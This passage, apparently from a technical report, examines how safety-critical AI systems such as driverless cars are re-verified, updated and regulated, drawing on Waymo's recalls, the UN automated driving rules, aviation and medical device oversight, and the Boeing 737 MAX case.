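### How much of the old evidence still counts

Suppose the old version drove 100 million miles without a certain kind of failure, which puts the upper bound on that failure's rate at 0.03 per million miles. Engineers then change how the car drives on freeways, which account for a tenth of those miles. If they can show that the change has no effect elsewhere, the other 90 million miles still count as evidence, but the freeway miles don't, because they were driven by the software that was replaced.

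After a million clean freeway miles with the new version, the bound for freeways is 3 per million. The combined bound is:

**(0.1 × 3) + (0.9 × 3/90) = 0.33 per million miles**

The evidence is 11 times weaker than before, although nine tenths of the driving has not changed. (Adding two 95 percent bounds gives a result with at least 90 percent confidence.) A retrained network is a harder case, because engineers may be unable to show that any part of the driving is unaffected. They can run both versions on old recordings and study every case where the cars would have acted differently. If there are few differences, the old miles are still useful evidence about common situations, but the recordings contain few of the rare situations that safety targets address.

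The reliability estimate for an old version can be too optimistic a starting point for assessing its replacement, even when engineers are certain that the replacement is better (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*).

In an invented example, engineers think there is an even chance that the old version never fails and an even chance that it fails about once in 100 hours. They use the same estimate for the new version and run it for 500 hours without a failure. A fault that frequent would almost certainly have appeared, so they calculate only a 0.7 percent chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours. But the improvement may have made the fault ten times rarer without removing it, which also makes it harder to find by testing. A fault that appears about once in 1,000 hours has a 61 percent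 chance of escaping the 500-hour test. If the engineers had assumed an even chance of that rarer fault, they would have calculated a 24 percent chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours.

### Staged release and withdrawal

Repeated tests can miss a regression, so developers release a new version in stages. They may first run it in shadow mode, then let it drive a few cars, and extend it to the fleet only if those cars do no worse than the rest. Waymo installed its school bus hotfix over 12 days.

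A small first stage reveals only frequent problems. The 12 school bus citations occurred over 51 days, which is one per 13,000 car-days if all 3,067 cars were in use. At that rate, a two-week trial with 100 cars, or 1,400 car-days, would have had about a 10 percent chance of producing even one citation. The chance would have been higher in a trial near schools, and citations leave out violations that nobody reported. A staged release therefore needs a safety performance indicator more sensitive than citations, such as the number of times a car moves while a bus's stop arm is out.

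Engineers need to decide before the release which results will stop it. Otherwise, the people who built the new version will judge ambiguous results when they already want to continue. A *rollback*, which puts the previous version back, is quick only if engineers have kept that version ready and it still works with the current maps, sensors and other software.

Rolling back to the software from before 20 August would probably have ended the school bus regression sooner than a hotfix, but it would also have removed any safety improvements in the later releases. A rollback would not have helped with floods and construction zones, because the recalls cover software going back to March 2022. When every earlier version has the same fault, restricting operation is the only quick protection.

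### Whether Waymo's repairs worked

| Problem | Vehicles recalled | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | Hotfix, 5–17 November 2025 | More violations, and a federal inquiry into the repair |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Restrictions from 20 April 2026, with a permanent repair still in development on 6 May | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, 16–29 June 2026 | More entries into closed lanes, a state ban and a new recall |

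The Austin school district had counted 24 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles by mid-January 2026, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. NHTSA's inquiry into the repair, opened in November 2026, covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents came after the repair, and that Waymo replied it had received no citations since March.

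Both statements can be true, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix reached every car, and NHTSA's inquiry began almost a year after that. If there had been 20 incidents before the hotfix and 30 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by about three quarters, even though most incidents came after the hotfix. The later incidents show that the hotfix was incomplete or that there were other causes. To tell how much it helped, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

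The evidence on floods is less clear. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. It does not say whether the cars entered those streets after the April restrictions. The earlier accounts mention flooded cars only in Texas, so the pause in Georgia may mean the restrictions missed some places.

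The problem came back on freeways, where Waymo began to resume driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will last until the company demonstrates "effective corrective actions".

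Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a new recall over closed lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles according to Rivers's (2026) *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative source, reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury, and Waymo was still working on the repair on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

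The June software may have made such entries rarer, but it did not remove the hazard. A freeway closure can involve cones, signs, parked trucks or police cars in many arrangements, and software that engineers have corrected for the arrangements in their recordings may still fail on a new one.

### Why repairs can pay off even when some fail

Repair may still help after repeated failures like these. *Does Software Have to Be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) derives upper limits on the expected number of failures and accidents for software that engineers correct after it fails in service.

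The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Suppose the software starts with *N* faults, and every failure leads to a repair that removes the fault responsible with probability *r*. Each fault then causes at most 1/*r* failures on average before it is gone. If a failure causes an accident with probability *a*, and each repair adds *b* new faults on average, the limit is:

**expected accidents over the fleet's whole life ≤ a × N / (r − b)**

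With 20 faults, repairs that work half the time, one new fault for every ten repairs and one accident for every ten failures, the limit is 0.1 × 20 / 0.4, or five accidents. This limit doesn't depend on the fleet's size or how long it operates. Without repairs, accidents would keep rising with the hours driven. If the fleet keeps operating while engineers work on a repair, each fault can cause extra failures. These matter most when faults are frequent and repairs are slow.

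The result holds only if the number of faults is finite and each causes failures at a steady rate, which requires stable conditions of use. People also have to notice failures and trace them to the right fault. Repairs must remove faults faster than they add them, because if *b* reaches *r* there is no limit. Most failures must also be survivable, so the model should not reassure the operator of a reactor, where even one accident may be too many.

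Driverless cars fit some of these assumptions better than others. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, so Waymo could learn from them before anyone was hurt. But in new cities and on freeways the cars face new situations, which has much the same effect as increasing *N*. A learned component also has no fixed list of faults, and retraining may bring back one that engineers had removed. Three recalls are too few to estimate *r* or *b*, but the record on school buses and freeways is a reason not to assume *r* is close to one.

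### Changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from careless updates, but it can also delay the repair of a model that is getting worse. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

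In its guidance on predetermined change control plans, which became final for AI devices in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for three documents. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update, including the criteria the new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination, and how the protocol controls the risks.

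A plan for software that reads chest X-rays might allow retraining with images from new scanners. It could require the new version to detect at least as many cases as the old one on test images that the developers have never used. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a version that fails this test or one that has been changed to detect a different disease.

A revision plan's effectiveness depends on its criteria. The pedestrian detector that missed half of the wheelchair users would have passed under a plan that required only a higher average. Separate limits for each important group would have prevented this, provided that the test included enough people from each.

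Such plans probably cover only a small minority of AI devices so far. The FDA's public list of AI devices had more than 1,000 entries when the guidance became final, and the FDA had authorised most of them before the law allowed for plans or soon afterwards. A plan is also of limited use if the manufacturer does not monitor its device, because the manufacturer won't know when to retrain.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

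A model that keeps learning in use can follow gradual changes, such as an ageing patient population, much sooner than a frozen model, because it doesn't wait for engineers to prepare a release. In a safety-critical system, this is also a disadvantage, because every adjustment creates a new version with almost no record of its own. If 1,000 cars drive ten hours a day and their shared model changes every night, each version collects only 10,000 hours of driving, which is enough to bound its failure rate at 3 in 10,000 hours if no failures occur.

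Frequent updates also create more opportunities for regressions. If each update had a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious regression, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 4 percent with four releases and 97 percent with daily updates. Daily updates are smaller, so each should carry less risk, but the risk per update would have to be about 90 times lower to match the yearly risk of four releases. A hospital model updated nightly could also learn to treat its own successful warnings as false alarms before anyone has examined the records.

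Developers can get most of the benefit of learning in use without these risks. They can collect data continuously and train a candidate in the background while the frozen version stays deployed, then freeze the candidate, test it and release it in stages. This takes longer, but people know which version is running and can go back to the previous one.

Letting a deployed model keep learning is easier to justify when it can adjust only a few numbers within tested limits and the right answer becomes available quickly. For example, a car might correct a small drift in a sensor's alignment. Engineers can test the whole permitted range in advance and have the car request service when it reaches the limit. They can't do the same for a pedestrian detector that rewrites its own weights overnight, because its changes have no defined range.

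## How industries organise verification and maintenance

After a retrained model passes its tests, someone other than the people who built it usually has to approve it. Aviation, medicine, plant control and, more recently, automated driving organise verification and maintenance as a *safety lifecycle*, a sequence of steps from the first hazard analysis to the last change before retirement. The sectors differ mainly in who approves a system and how much evidence that approver can demand.

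### The steps and the records they leave

| Step | Who usually does it | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The developer's safety engineers, with people who know how the system will be used | A hazard log with the severity and status of each hazard |
| Safety requirements | Safety engineers and system designers | A specification that links each requirement to a hazard |
| Design | Developers | A design description and, for a learned component, records of its training data |
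| Independent verification | People who did not build the part | Test plans, results and a list of open problems |
| Approval | A regulator, an outside assessor or, for US cars, the manufacturer | A certificate, licence or declaration |
| Monitoring | The operator and the manufacturer | Logs, incident reports and performance reviews |
| Controlled change | The manufacturer, with the approver's consent if the change is large | An impact analysis, new test results and a revised safety case |

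Each record has to link to the one before it so that an impact analysis doesn't rely on guesswork. For example, if an engineer wants to raise the confidence threshold in a car's pedestrian detector, the records should lead from the threshold to the requirement it serves, then to the hazard of hitting someone, and then to the tests that supported the old value.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, distinguishes between assessment by an independent person, department and organisation, and calls for more separation where a failure would do more harm. Even a separate company has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays it and may hire it again.

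The people who see a system fail often can't explain the failure. A hospital may notice strange results from a model without knowing how the supplier trained it, and the supplier may never hear about the results. Aviation deals with this through mandatory reporting. Sofema's *CAMO.A.125 — Occurrence reporting*, an unofficial guide to European rules, explains that companies managing aircraft maintenance must report dangerous defects to both the aviation authority and the holder of the aircraft's type certificate, normally the manufacturer.

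### How four standards divide the work on a car

Car developers draw on four standards that address different causes of harm, and the Tempe crash helps to separate them.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions, such as a radar that stops working or a braking computer that restarts at the wrong moment. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. The rating determines how strict the development must be, from level A up to level D. For a driverless car, engineers can't count much on people avoiding the harm, because nobody is at the wheel. Uber's car logged no malfunction in Tempe, so work under ISO 26262 alone could have left its main faults in place.

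ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Uber's failure to plan for people crossing away from a crosswalk is an example. The standard also covers misuse that designers could have foreseen. Engineers look for conditions that trigger design weaknesses and try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios they don't yet know about.

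ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including requirements for training data, testing of the trained model and checks after release. A team following it would have had to consider whether its data included people pushing bicycles at night. The document is a publicly available specification, a provisional ISO document that must become a full standard or lapse within about six years.

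UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists topics the case must address, including safety performance indicators, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a minimum standard for the car's driving performance.

None of the four is a law, but a company can use them as evidence when a regulator asks how it knows its car is safe.

### The UN rules for automated driving

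The most complete public rules for this lifecycle come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two texts with the same technical content. They apply to systems that do all of the driving within an operational design domain, including those that can hand control back to a person.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two texts have different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into national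 law.

The template entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote. Twelve parties backed it, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that members are then expected to start incorporating some or all of it, or to explain in writing why they can't.

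The United Nations (2026) sent its members formal notice of Regulation 185 on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month.

#### The company and its safety case

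The rules first require the manufacturer to run a *safety management system*, meaning the people, responsibilities and procedures that keep its products safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the January 2026 draft, describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external, of development, production and use. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority would check that the company's safety policy sets objectives, recognises the risks of automated driving and assigns responsibility. The company would also need training plans, qualified people in roles that affect safety, and a way to pass on information.

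The NTSB found that the group running Uber's self-driving car tests had no safety manager and no formal safety plan when one of its cars hit a pedestrian in Tempe. An auditor could have found both gaps without driving the car.

For each automated driving feature, the manufacturer must also write a safety case showing that the feature poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The case must define the operational design domain, including the roads, weather, light and traffic it covers. The January draft also contains unqualified requirements, such as that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical limits. The June text changed details of the draft, including its provisions on fallbacks and data recording.

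In countries that apply Regulation 185, the approval authority reviews the case. Switzerland asked whether every country that accepts an approval needs authority staff with particular competencies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's representative replied that the requirement covers only the authority that grants the approval. Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the process, but a weak review in one country can let unsafe cars onto the roads of many others.

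#### Credible tests

Manufacturers have to support the safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. They must also show that each test environment is fit for its purpose. For a simulator, this includes knowing where its results stop being reliable. Authorities can examine this evidence and ask for demonstrations or further tests.

The draft's requirements for simulators are very detailed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and their suppliers in the United States, complained that they covered even the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. It also objected that the draft didn't define how much validation is enough. The requirements are unbalanced, because a company could have excellent records of how it built its simulator and still not know how many simulated encounters it needs.

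#### Monitoring, reporting and updates

Manufacturers must keep monitoring their cars in service and investigate safety problems. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes three tiers of reporting in the draft. Manufacturers give prompt notice of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and send periodic reports on broader trends. Cars must also carry a recorder that stores data about such events in a standard format.

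What counts as an occurrence is still in dispute. The Alliance pointed out that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a threshold based on towing could include a slow bump that breaks a sensor. But a threshold that is too high can exclude incidents that reveal a fault without injuring anyone, such as Waymo's closed-lane and school bus incidents.

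The length of a reporting deadline matters because the fleet keeps driving. Since June 2025, NHTSA's Standing General Order has given US companies five days to report the most serious crashes. Waymo's cars covered about 550,000 miles a day in the spring of 2026. At that rate, they would drive 2.7 million miles in five days and more than 16 million in a month. NHTSA (2026) has asked for permission to continue the scheme for three years in a streamlined form.

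Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles along with crashes, because a fleet with 30 crashes in 3 million miles crashes 20 times as often as one with 30 crashes in 60 million. Consumer Reports also wants each report to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain and whether a remote worker was involved, as one was in one of Waymo's school bus violations.

Routine vehicle inspections cannot replace this monitoring. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that inspectors' existing procedures were not designed for automated driving, and describes in-use assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational". According to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model is a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment, followed by a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs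 vehicle software updates.

When the forum met in November 2026, it had not yet finished its guidance on applying the rules. It plans at least two rounds of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, final drafts are due by January 2029.

### Aviation

Aircraft manufacturers need a type certificate before they can sell a design, and airlines then maintain each aircraft under an approved programme. Learned components are hard to certify because engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements as they do with code.

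The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes *learning assurance* in its 2024 concept paper. Developers would show that their data covers the operational design domain, control how they train the model, and verify it both after training and after converting it for the aircraft's computer. The paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and only if developers freeze the model before approval. In November 2025 EASA began turning this guidance into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which was open for comment until February 2026. Manufacturers can't yet treat the proposal as a settled route to approval.

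ED-324/ARP6983, a process for developing aircraft systems with learned components, is to supply the engineering detail. The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing it jointly, and it was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Its first edition concentrates on models that learn from labelled data before deployment and excludes any that keep learning in flight.

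Aviation's rules for existing aircraft are much more mature. When an authority finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict those aircraft. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer. On 28 November EASA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to deal with the problem before the next normal flight. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, and the remedy for most was to return to the previous software.

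The example involved no learned component, but it shows how much a directive depends on earlier steps. Airbus had to know which aircraft had which software, and the old version had to be ready to install. Directives also depend on prompt reporting. Transport Malta tells organisations to report occurrences within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, as EU rules require. Failing to carry out a directive correctly is also reportable, according to Sofema.

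### Medical devices

In the United States, the FDA reviews most AI medical devices before sale, usually by checking whether a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. In the EU, private organisations called *notified bodies*, which governments supervise, assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Manufacturers in both places keep a risk file and a quality system. Significant changes to a device need further review unless a predetermined change control plan or a similar agreement covers them.

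After a medical device goes on sale, US manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. EU rules normally allow 15 days for a serious incident, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. The EU also requires manufacturers to collect performance data throughout a device's life, and makers of higher-risk devices must summarise it at least once a year.

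Incident reports are a poor way to find out that a model has become less accurate. If an infusion pump delivers too much of a drug, a nurse can see the error, but a cancer that an AI misses looks like an ordinary difficult case, so nobody may think to file a report. In draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to plan for monitoring performance in use, but the draft is not binding.

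### Industrial and nuclear control

IEC 61508 covers protective functions in factories, chemical plants and other installations. Its second edition dates from 2010, and a third has been in preparation for several years. Engineers give each protective function a *safety integrity level* from 1 to 4. For a function that acts no more than about once a year, the levels set these limits on the average probability of failure on demand:

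| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The shutdown system in the earlier example, which acted about once a year and failed once in 10,000 demands, is on the border between levels 3 and 4. The level also determines which development methods engineers should use. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

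ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is more permissive. It sorts uses of AI by how they affect safety. They range from AI that makes decisions inside the protective function to AI that engineers have separated so thoroughly that it can't affect safety. Between these is AI that stays outside the protective function but can change how often that function has to act, such as an AI controller in a plant with a conventional shutdown system. The report also distinguishes between technology that existing standards can handle, technology that needs extra methods, and technology for which nobody has identified adequate methods. It contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that will.

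Nuclear regulators have so far issued principles instead of detailed rules. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States advise operators to match their precautions to the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy. An AI that helps staff to schedule maintenance needs far less evidence of safety than one that adjusts a reactor. The paper leaves existing licensing rules in place, so an operator who wants AI in a protective function still has to satisfy requirements written for systems that engineers can fully analyse. This favours the architecture in which a conventional shutdown system backs up the AI.

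### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act applies across sectors, and its strictest safety duties cover *high-risk* systems. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas or electricity, and AI in products such as medical devices.

Companies that develop these systems must manage risk throughout each system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. They must then revisit the analysis using data from the system in service. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Developers of systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

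Developers need a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data once a system is on the market. They normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone died and two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Manufacturers report harm from medical devices under the device rules, so they don't have to report the same injury twice. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer defined in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

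These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. The law moved the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules. This is one reason for EASA's proposal. A driverless car will therefore need approval under vehicle law, and the Act will affect it only through later changes to that law.

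### Does process regulation reward paperwork?

Most of these rules regulate how companies work and what they document. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the driving rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Both carmakers and consumer advocates have criticised this approach. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, supported adopting the rules but argued that process regulation "does not establish a safety performance floor" and that an outside reviewer's judgment is as subjective as the company's. It wanted measurable criteria for specific scenarios. Consumer Reports feared that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, a safety case that no outsider examines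 would become a "documentation exercise". Both groups objected to the benchmark of a competent and careful driver because there is no method for measuring it. Proposed guidance would let each manufacturer explain its own method, with none presumed better than another, which will make cars from different companies hard to compare.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's manufacturer had left about 40 percent of the hazards open without making this clear, and that the customer and an independent adviser had accepted the work without proper scrutiny. All three organisations had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

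A fixed test can miss dangerous faults in a self-driving car. A car that mishandles one dangerous situation in 100 would pass a test of 50 randomly chosen situations about 60 percent of the time. If the manufacturer knows the 50 in advance, it can train the car for them and pass every time without improving elsewhere. Volkswagen went further with its diesel cars, fitting software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Self-driving cars also keep meeting situations that no test included, such as a new arrangement of cones on a freeway. A regulator can't write a test for every such situation, but it can require companies to look for them and act on what they find.

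This reply is a convincing case against relying on fixed tests alone, but it doesn't justify having none. Prospective drivers must pass an eye test, which is a poor measure of how well they drive but keeps out those who can't see the road. In a Consumer Reports survey, 79 percent of US adults supported a similar "vision test" for automated cars. A regulator could require every car to detect pedestrians at set distances by day and night, vary the test details without notice, and rely on the safety case for everything else. China seems to be moving in this direction. Its representative told the UN forum in January that its national rules would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

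The UN rules also have gaps that make the paperwork problem worse. In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper identifying requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that match no requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A manufacturer could promise to meet a requirement that nobody has a duty to check. Japan has raised concerns about driving systems that consist of a single AI model, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its root cause. A safety case for such a car can't include separate evidence for detection, prediction and steering, so it has to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle.

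The Netherlands has proposed going further towards process regulation. Companies would run an audited AI management system instead of seeking a new approval for each model update. This would speed up repairs, but routine updates can also introduce faults, as happened when one made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses. The proposal would be safer if it exempted only updates that pass predefined regression tests and kept outside review for changes to how the car perceives or responds to people.

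Process rules work best when reviewers understand the technology, can choose which tests to require and have the power to refuse approval. Aviation authorities have that power and use it. US regulators of driverless cars mostly act after the cars are on the road, so requiring a safety case would be an improvement only if someone outside the company had to approve it.

### Who accepts the evidence in each sector

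| Sector | Who accepts the evidence | What has to be monitored | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars under UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority, whose decision other members recognise | Critical and significant occurrences, and broader trends | An occurrence, an audit finding or a change that affects the approval |
| Cars in the United States | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | Crashes that meet federal criteria | A suspected defect, which may lead to a recall |
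| Aircraft | An aviation authority such as EASA or the FAA | Defects and incidents | A design change, or an unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the type |
| Medical devices in the United States | The FDA, for devices that need its review | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | An incident, a recall or a significant change outside an agreed plan |
| Medical devices in the EU | A notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | Serious incidents and performance in use | An incident, a significant change or a scheduled report |
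| Industrial plants | The plant's owner and an independent assessor, subject to inspection | Demands on protective functions, failures and proof-test results | A modification, a failed proof test or more demands than the design assumed |
| Nuclear plants | The nuclear regulator | Safety system failures and other reportable events | An event, a modification or, in many countries, a review every ten years |
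| Other high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The developer itself for most uses | Performance throughout the system's life, and serious incidents | A serious incident or a substantial modification |

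## Whether each of the three activities is needed

Regulators in all these sectors ask for some mix of protective design, tests and monitoring in service. But a legal requirement doesn't prove that an activity is necessary, and each activity takes time and money. A calculation with invented numbers gives a first idea of what a developer would lose by leaving one out.

### The same system with parts missing

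Suppose the AI in a driverless car produces an unsafe output once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. Design faults make its guard fail on 0.001 of demands. Hidden faults add about 0.0004, which is the average with monthly proof tests if one such fault arises every million hours. The accident rate is the rate of demands multiplied by the guard's chance of failing:

**10⁻⁵ × (0.001 + 0.0004) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour**

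| Version of the system | Unsafe outputs per hour | Chance that the guard fails | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested guard with monthly checks | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0014 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| No guard | 10⁻⁵ | No guard to fail | 10⁻⁵ |
| Untested guard that in fact misses one demand in ten | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| No checks for five years, and ten times more unsafe outputs | 10⁻⁴ | 0.023 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

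If every accident killed one person, the complete system would be about 20 times safer than ordinary US driving, and each of the other versions would be deadlier than ordinary driving.

Testing gives the developer a chance to discover that the guard misses one demand in ten and to repair it before anyone gets hurt. The tests themselves don't improve the guard, so an untested guard that was just as good would have the same accident rate.

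In the last row, the AI produces unsafe outputs more often, perhaps because the company has moved its cars to busier streets, and nobody checks the guard for hidden faults. The first change alone would raise the accident rate tenfold, and the second about sixteenfold. Together they raise it about 160-fold, because the two effects multiply.

The size of each loss depends on the chosen numbers. If the untested guard missed one demand in 100 instead of one in ten, the accident rate would be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the car would still be safer than a human driver.

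### Testing the parts instead of the whole

By the rule of three, showing directly that the complete system has at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour would take about 2 × 10⁸ accident-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars running nonstop would need more than 20 years to accumulate that many hours.

Testing the parts is much quicker. Showing that the AI makes at most one unsafe output in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of operation without an unsafe output, which the same fleet could complete in less than two weeks. Showing that the guard's design fails on at most one in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 demands in a row without a failure, and testers can create those in a simulator or on a track. If the supplier has no records from other products, providing evidence for the hidden-fault rate takes about 3 million hours of guard operation without a fault, or four months for the fleet.

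A strong reason to combine a guard with tests is that the guard splits one unmeasurable rate into several rates that tests can measure.

Multiplying the results is valid only if the guard works at least as well in situations where the AI fails as it did in testing. Suppose a tenth of the AI's unsafe outputs occur in heavy spray, where the guard fails one time in ten, but the testers never tried the guard in spray. They would still calculate 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour, but the true rate would be about eight times higher. A direct test of the whole system wouldn't depend on this assumption.

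The more reliable an AI is, the fewer failures testers have to learn from when they try to identify the situations in which it fails and test the guard in them. An AI that produces one unsafe output per 100,000 hours of driving would provide only about three examples in 300,000 hours.

Monitoring after release can reveal gaps in the guard tests. In a year of continuous driving, the fleet of 1,000 cars would produce about 88 unsafe outputs. If nine of them happened in spray, engineers would know that the tests had left something out. The calculation that makes it practical to test the system before release therefore depends on an assumption that developers can check properly only after release.

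### Boeing's flight control software

Real accidents can show whether weaknesses like these occur in practice. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. The crashes involved conventional software called MCAS, not a learned component. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. In both crashes, a faulty sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air triggered MCAS while the pilots tried to keep the nose up.

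The architecture was weak because MCAS could act on data from a single sensor. According to AirInsight's account of a congressional investigation, Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, although most of them didn't know the software existed. Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

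Fortune (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation and concluded that this could be catastrophic. Despite this warning from testing, Boeing released a design that depended on pilots responding in time.

Revision was also slow. Authorities grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. ASIS International quotes Peter DeFazio, chair of the House committee, as accusing Boeing and the FAA of gambling with public safety between the two crashes. Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required MCAS to use data from two sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

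The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, secretive management and poor oversight, in conclusions quoted in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but the single sensor and the five months between the crashes are not in dispute.

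### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

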